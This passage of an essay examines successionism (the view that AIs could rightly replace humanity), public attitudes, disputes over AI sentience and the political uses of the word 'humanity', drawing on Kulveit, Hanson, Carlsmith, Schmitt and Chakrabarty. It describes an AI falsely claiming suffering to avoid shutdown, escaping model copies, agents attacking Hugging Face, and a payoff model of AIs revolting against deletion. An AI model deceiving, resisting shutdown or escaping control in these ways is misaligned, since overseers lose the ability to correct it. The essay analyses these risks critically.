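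Some successionists think the potential value of an AI future outweighs this doubt. Suppose a human future is worth 10 units, and a future that gave every resource to AIs would be worth 2,000 if the AIs have good experiences and nothing if they don't. Even a 1 per cent chance of good experiences would make the AI future worth 20 units on average, twice as much as the human one.

But AIs and humans could both survive. If humans could have their 10 units with 1 per cent of the resources, AIs could have the other 99 per cent. Giving AIs the last 1 per cent too would lose the humans' 10 units and add 20 if AIs had good experiences, or nothing if they had none. Replacing humans would therefore be worthwhile only if the chance that AIs had good experiences was above 50 per cent. Even if they certainly did, the total would rise only from 1,990 to 2,000.

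| Choice | Total if AIs have good experiences | Total if AIs have no experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 | 10 |
| AIs with 99 per cent of resources, humans with 1 per cent | 1,990 | 10 |
| AIs only | 2,000 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that AIs would mostly suffer, which would make both futures with AIs worse than nothing. But they show that an argument for creating happy AIs is a weak argument for getting rid of humans. A successionist would also have to show that keeping humans would hinder the creation of happy AIs.

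Some people avoid the question of consciousness by claiming that having goals is enough to make an AI's life valuable. On that view, an AI that turned the world into paperclips might be a worthy heir, because it would be achieving its goals. Successionists like Faggella, who cares about consciousness, would presumably reject such an heir.

### Which AIs would inherit

The conclusion is also only that replacement *could* be good. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the kind that will happen if nobody prevents it. Firms under heavy competition are training AIs to write software and answer customers' questions, and it would be surprising if this happened to produce the ideal heirs to the universe.

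It is also difficult to say what the ideal would be. If someone offered to replace a forest with greener plastic plants and louder birdsong, many people would object, though they might struggle to list everything they would miss. A successionist could say that the plastic forest is simply a bad design and that a better one might have taller trees, more wildlife and no mosquitoes. That reply is reasonable, but humans who had been replaced could not come back to correct a mistake about consciousness the way people can replant a bad forest.

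A successionist therefore seems to have good reason to wait. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that someone who wants to maximise total happiness should accept a delay of over ten million years in colonising space if it reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. If there is even a small chance that today's AIs would make poor successors, the same reasoning supports spending a few centuries finding out whether they would.

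Some successionists reply that humanity may not have centuries left. If people are likely to destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases anyway, an AI that outlives us might at least keep some form of intelligence going. This reply holds only if human extinction is very likely without AI and the AI is good at surviving without us. It also supports building an AI as insurance, which is different from letting it take over while we are still here.

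### Consent and inheritance

Nobody has asked most people whether they want AI to replace humanity. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists, who favor replacement, could succeed mainly through force or deception. He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later.

Successionists can reply that no generation has obtained such consent. Medieval farmers didn't agree to the industrial revolution, and many would have hated the world it made. Hanson develops this idea in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, using "descendant" in a technical sense from the general theory of evolution to mean anything that inherits our features and can pass them on, with or without our DNA. Humans have long evolved mainly through culture, and AIs are now inheriting much of that culture. Hanson thinks evolved creatures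 tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent towards descendants, and that we should be indulgent towards AIs.

Hanson defines "descendants" so broadly that the definition can't settle what we owe to AIs. He accepts that if you kick a pebble and it hits other pebbles, they are technically your descendants too, though not very valuable ones. A reader objected that people are attached to particular people and to humanity, and rarely care about descendants as such.

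Hanson also says the descendants who most deserve indulgence include those who least hurt our *other* descendants. An AI that drove humanity to extinction would do very badly by this standard, since it would hurt every human child. His argument is therefore a stronger case for indulging AIs that share the world with our grandchildren than AIs that replace them.

The comparison with medieval farmers has a similar weakness. The industrial revolution changed how the farmers' descendants lived, but the farmers still had descendants. Parents generally accept that their children will run the world one day, but few would accept their children dying so that something else can run it.

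### Why the view may spread

Kulveit asks why people might come to believe successionism, leaving aside whether it is true. He thinks many people who build AI face a painful conflict because they know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, but they are helping to make it more powerful and want to see themselves as good. Others may be sad that machines will outdo them, afraid of extinction, anxious to be on the winning side, or used to thinking that technological progress makes life better.

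A belief that relieves this discomfort has an advantage over one that makes it worse, whether or not it is true. Successionism offers a great deal of relief. If AI is our rightful heir, the engineer who builds it is a hero, human obsolescence is part of a noble story and the future will be good. People can also relieve the discomfort by telling themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, and Kulveit doesn't claim that successionism is the usual response.

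He thinks successionism would borrow most of its parts from older ideas:

- contempt for humans as cruel or stupid animals
- the expansion of moral concern to groups that people used to exclude
- the hope that our children will surpass us
- the belief that history has a direction
- admiration for the strong

AI systems could also spread successionist ideas. Kulveit expects them to spread mostly softer versions, such as talk of partnership between humans and AIs, because personas that win sympathy are more likely to persist and because firms discourage anything more threatening.

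Readers objected that explaining why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. Someone could explain the fear of AI just as neatly, by saying that people enjoy knowing a terrible secret, or find it restful to think that doom is likely and failure won't be their fault. If such explanations were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit almost every belief. One reader also doubted that successionists feel the conflict at all, since many of them may assume that progress is good and never become frightened.

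Kulveit replied that he had picked successionism partly because it isn't useful for predicting or building anything, so its spread needs some other explanation. He doubts that the arguments explain it, because almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and he thinks those who examine the arguments find clear mistakes. But this reply depends on the arguments being bad, which his account of how beliefs spread can't establish by itself. His account does predict that successionism will be more common among people who work closer to advanced AI and will become more common as such AI approaches, and both predictions could be tested.

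### How many people agree

No sound survey seems to have measured how many people, or how many AI researchers, would accept human replacement. The closest figures come from surveys on other questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A researcher's estimate doesn't show whether they would be horrified by that outcome or content with it.

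YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 45 per cent were not very or not at all concerned. Among those who had worked in the technology industry, 51 per cent were not concerned. But people can be unconcerned because they think extinction is very unlikely, so these figures don't show how many would welcome it.

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave successionism its name, expects between 1 and 10 per cent of humans to go along with an economy that gradually stops needing people. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he predicts that these people will gain power as this happens, until AIs replace them too. That share is 80 to 800 million people today. The estimate is his personal forecast, and it includes people who merely tolerate the change as well as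 those who want it.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price about technologists whom Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline overstates the article, which describes some of them only as fairly comfortable with the prospect. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a major AI firm who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. The employee told Teslo that this was "not my preferred outcome", so he is resigned to it rather than in favour of it.

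A useful survey would describe a future in which AIs flourished and humans had died out, then ask whether people would accept it, how they would feel if the AIs weren't conscious, and what they would do to prevent it. It would also have to reach people at the leading AI firms, because their views could hardly be inferred from an average for all of humanity. A few dozen successionists with access to the strongest models could matter more than millions without that access.

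### Divided over AI sentience

Many more people could argue about whether AIs can suffer than about whether AIs should replace us. Birch, of the London School of Economics, warned in 2024 of serious social ruptures over AI sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. He expects some people to see others as cruelly exploiting AIs, and to be seen as deluded in return. The psychologist Lucius Caviola has likewise forecast that AI rights could become a deeply divisive political issue. People who love an AI companion would have a strong reason to demand rights for it, while firms and customers who rely on cheap AI labour would have a strong reason to refuse.

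These are forecasts, and the protests over GPT-4o are only a small sign that such a movement could form. Past disputes about who deserves moral concern have had very different results. Americans fought a civil war over slavery, but people who think eating meat is murder mostly live peacefully alongside people who eat it. A dispute over AI sentience could turn violent or stay peaceful, or most people might lose interest.

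Unlike farm animals, AIs can argue their own case. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off would have a reason to say it was suffering, whether or not it was. Many people convinced by this claim would completely oppose an AI takeover, but they might also oppose a shutdown. A's leaders could have only a few hours to persuade them on the night when copies of X's model escape.

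## Whether the word "humanity" misleads

In those few hours, A's leaders would probably announce that humanity was in danger. Even if they were right, the word could cause trouble. They might use it to gain an advantage over B, or to draw attention away from firm X, which built the escaped AI. They might also convince AIs that had nothing to do with the escape that people were now their enemies.

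### Speaking in humanity's name

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that politics rests on the distinction between friends and enemies. By an enemy he meant a group that another group might have to fight to preserve its own way of life. In *The Concept of the Political*, a translation of a 1932 text, Schmitt (2007) argues that humanity can't wage war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet"; the people on both sides of any war are human.

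A state that says it is fighting for humanity claims a word that applies equally to its opponent. Schmitt adapts a line from the French anarchist Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He also thought wars fought in humanity's name would be especially cruel, because anyone who fights against humanity seems to fall outside it. He cites Francis Bacon's claim that nature itself had outlawed certain peoples, such as American Indians, for eating human flesh.

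Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and published anti-Semitic works in defence of the regime. The Nazis killed millions while openly fighting for one race, so a war can be inhuman without anyone invoking humanity. Appeals to humanity have also helped the weak. Schmitt himself notes that in the eighteenth century people used the idea of humanity to attack the privileges of aristocrats.

A hostile AI would be on this planet without being human, so Schmitt's reason for saying that humanity has no enemy wouldn't apply to it. But he also thought that a political group must be able to decide for itself who its enemies are, and humanity has no way to do that. A particular government would have to decide, and the others would have to trust its judgement.

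In the case of the two states and three firms, suppose A declares that firm Z's model is as dangerous as X's and bombs the data centre in B where Z trained it. A's leaders might sincerely believe they were protecting everyone, but B would see an attack by A. A treaty might not resolve this disagreement. In the Kellogg Pact of 1928, states condemned war but kept the right to defend themselves, and Schmitt points out that each state decided for itself when this right applied. A promise to use force only against rogue AIs would likewise leave each state to decide for itself when force was allowed.

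Firms and states also invoke humanity when they race to build advanced AI. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity. A firm can argue that someone will build superintelligence soon, so everyone will be safer if the most careful developer builds it first. A government can make the same argument for its own country.

Suppose three firms each believe that their own AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a rival's would have a 20 per cent chance. Each races to protect everyone. If racing raises the winner's risk to 25 per cent, people are in more danger than if the least careful firm had worked alone at its own pace.

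All three firms may be sincere, so Proudhon's line is too harsh. But sincerity doesn't entitle a firm to take this risk on behalf of eight billion people. We can test a firm's argument by asking whether it would accept the same argument from a rival, and what it has agreed to give up. In the same charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building advanced AI first, and to help it instead. Such a promise makes a claim to serve humanity more believable, provided outsiders can tell when it applies.

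A warning that AI endangers humanity can be true even if the people giving it have selfish motives. A landlord who shouts "fire" may want his tenants out, but the building may still be burning, and the tenants would share the danger even if they had never agreed about anything. People who hear such a warning about AI should check the evidence and also ask who will hold power afterwards. Schmitt raised a similar question about a world unified by technology when he asked who would hold the "frightening power" that such an arrangement implied. Anyone who proposes an international body with the power to close data centres should have an answer.

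### Who builds AI and who faces the danger

Historians have had a similar dispute about climate change. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which humans have become powerful enough to alter the whole planet. *The climate of history* (Chakrabarty, 2009) argues that to understand this epoch, historians have to think of humans as a species as well as members of classes and nations. Farming began after the last ice age partly because the climate had become warm and stable. Human life has depended on that climate ever since, under capitalism and socialism alike.

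Chakrabarty accepts that rich countries produced more of the emissions and that nobody experiences being a species. But he thinks people share the catastrophe of climate change in a way they don't share an economic crisis, because there are "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged", and he gives the example of fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California.

Malm and Hornborg (2014) reply in *The geology of mankind?* that humankind in general neither created the fossil-fuel economy nor sustains it. They think that explaining climate change by evolved human traits, such as the ability to control fire, is bad analysis and also hinders action, presumably because nobody can regulate human nature. The rich also have some protection from climate change. The Netherlands, for example, can afford sea defences that Bangladesh can't.

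In *Climate and Capital* (2014), Chakrabarty answers other critics who blame climate change on inequality. He agrees that about a fifth of humanity is responsible for most past emissions, but he asks readers to imagine the same number of people sharing wealth more equally while still burning cheap fossil fuels. That world would be fairer but would warm faster, because the poor would consume more. Inequality helps explain who caused the warming, but the amount of warming depends on total emissions. The thought experiment is less convincing to someone who thinks the rich and powerful also chose to use fossil fuels.

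Responsibility for advanced AI is much more concentrated than responsibility for climate change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while a few firms train the strongest models. Customers, investors and everyone whose writing ended up in the training data also contribute, though most of those writers never agreed to help. But if the leading firms stopped training stronger models, their customers couldn't simply continue the work themselves. Saying "Humanity is building something that could destroy it" is therefore even more misleading than saying that humanity is changing the climate. It also makes the problem look harder than it is, because legislators can write rules for the few firms involved.

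Chakrabarty's thought experiment does carry over to AI in one respect, because spreading the technology more fairly would not by itself make it safe. If fifty countries each had a firm able to build superintelligence, more people would share the profits and the decisions, but more developers could make a fatal mistake. If each firm independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 64 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for three firms.

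Chakrabarty's remark about lifeboats fits extinction by AI better than it fits climate change, since money wouldn't save anyone. In less drastic outcomes, some people would do much better than others. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or things that AIs need (such as hardware, energy and land), and everyone else, who make up almost all of humanity. As AIs improve, he expects the first two groups to become richer relative to the third, so some humans would be on the winning side along with the AIs. If the change were sudden, most people could lose their wages and might starve without enough charity. Hanson suggests insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI took most jobs.

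People who face the same risk may also have different amounts to gain. A shareholder in firm X and a farmer who has never used a computer would both die if humans went extinct, but the shareholder would profit far more if all went well. Saying that "humanity is taking a gamble" wrongly implies that the farmer chose to take the risk.

Chakrabarty wants a global approach to politics "without the myth of a global identity". That seems right for AI, but it leaves open what to ask of firm X or of the farmer. In *Universality in the Climate Catastrophe*, Delestrade (2026) similarly criticizes Chakrabarty for saying too little about the particular, rather than for using a universal category. A warning about AI can avoid this weakness by stating who is in danger, who is building the system and who would lose out if it were stopped.

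### Drawing a line between humans and AIs

Hanson thinks fear of AI is partly prejudice. In Quillette, he describes "othering", or marking out a group for suspicion and hostility, as an attempt "to present a united front". He says people do it when they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate. They refuse to trade or negotiate with outsiders as they would among themselves, although he thinks the last few centuries show that trading with enemies usually works better. If he is right, people who talk about humanity against AI are trying to unite humans into one side, as well as describing them as one.

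In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson traces the fear of AIs to a rule of thumb that makes people wary of whatever differs from them. The rule is often sensible, because unfamiliar creatures are harder to predict. He thinks it misleads people about AIs, which inherit human culture and had shown little hostility towards people when he wrote. A reader replied that humans also evolved to fear predators, parasites and enemy tribes, and would be right to fear AIs that behaved like these threats. The agents that attacked Hugging Face have since shown that AIs can do harm without apparent hostility.

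In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith (2024) takes Hanson's charge of prejudice seriously but thinks Hanson hasn't done enough to support it. Many people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or create a future without value, which is prejudice only if they are wrong. Hanson argues that firms will train AIs to fit into the human economy, and Carlsmith thinks he infers too quickly from this that AIs will have roughly human values. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting humans would still restrain AIs that held most of the power.

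Some differences justify fear. Carlsmith says that if your neighbour Bob likes murder and you don't, you may reasonably try to stop him. Opponents of prejudice usually appeal to something people have in common, and they still need to explain why it is acceptable to own a laptop but not a slave. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and others who are very worried about AI generally care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and don't object to AIs being made of silicon.

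Hanson also argues that our human descendants will have values we would find alien, so it is arbitrary to fear only AIs. Carlsmith replies that if this is true, it is a reason to worry about both. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that almost any being, even one that wants to maximise suffering, is glad of whatever process gave it its values. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they didn't fix ours. He still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later minds will value, and he fears that humans will treat digital minds horribly.

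In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett says the essay overlooks part of Hanson's complaint, that people who treat AIs as an out-group also assume AIs are all alike. He observes that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a group. An AI trained to catch other AIs deceiving people might likewise just do its job, because it doesn't see itself as "an AI" fighting "the humans". Another reader thought Barnett was assuming that many AIs would be reliably aligned. If they aren't, the result could look much the same to us whether or not they unite.

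Barnett concedes that humans might give AIs a common cause, which they now lack, by excluding them all from the law. Spanish law gave Tlaxcaltecs and Aztecs a common cause in much the same way, by treating them all as "Indians".

Hanson thinks that if AIs revolted only to gain their own freedom, the main danger would be people refusing to free them out of fear. He thinks freeing them would cost their owners little. AIs are so easy to copy that competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them, so owning one wouldn't be worth much.

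Fear of a war with AIs could cause one. Suppose an AI values a peaceful working life at 50, a successful revolt at 100, and a failed revolt or deletion at 0. A revolt has a 40 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 40, and the AI prefers peace. Frightened humans then start deleting AIs on suspicion, which gives even an obedient AI a 30 per cent chance of deletion. Peace is now worth only 35, so the AI revolts. A more contented AI, which values a peaceful life at 90, still prefers peace because it is worth 63 after the same risk. But if the revolt frightens humans into deleting 60 per cent of AIs, that value falls to 36, and the contented AI revolts too.

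This spiral requires AIs that mind being deleted, notice how humans treat other AIs, and would otherwise have been fairly content. An AI that valued peace at 20 would revolt anyway, and legal rights would give it money to prepare with.

The reason humans restrict an AI therefore matters. Shutting down every copy of X's model after some have escaped is reasonable, because copies with the same parameters may do the same thing. Shutting down Y's model merely because it is also an AI would be closer to what Hanson condemns, and could turn a useful ally into an enemy. The case for shutting down Y's model would be stronger if X and Y had trained their models in very similar ways.

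A sense of common humanity may also help people cooperate. But the experiments by Jackson and colleagues encouraged that sense by making people think about robots, and Hanson worries about contrasting humans with machines. Leaders could avoid much of the problem by stressing what people stand to lose, without claiming that all AIs want to take it from them.

### Which uses survive

| What a speaker uses "humanity" for | Example | Verdict |
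|---|---|---|
| Saying who could be harmed | "AI could kill all of humanity" | Survives: people can share a danger without agreeing on anything |
| Asking people to cooperate | "We should prevent this for humanity's sake" | Survives, if the speaker also says who would bear the costs |
| Assigning responsibility | "Humanity is building its own replacement" | Fails: a few firms are building it, with help from their backers and customers |
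| Claiming authority | "We must win this race for humanity" | Fails, unless other people can check the claim and refuse |
| Describing a conflict | "This is humanity against the machines" | Rarely accurate, and could make the conflict more likely |

On the night of the escape, A's leaders could truthfully tell B that the missing copies endangered people in both countries. B would have more reason to believe them if they also admitted that a firm in A had built the copies and let B's engineers examine the firm's records. They wouldn't have to say anything about AIs in general, which matters because they might need Y's model the next morning.
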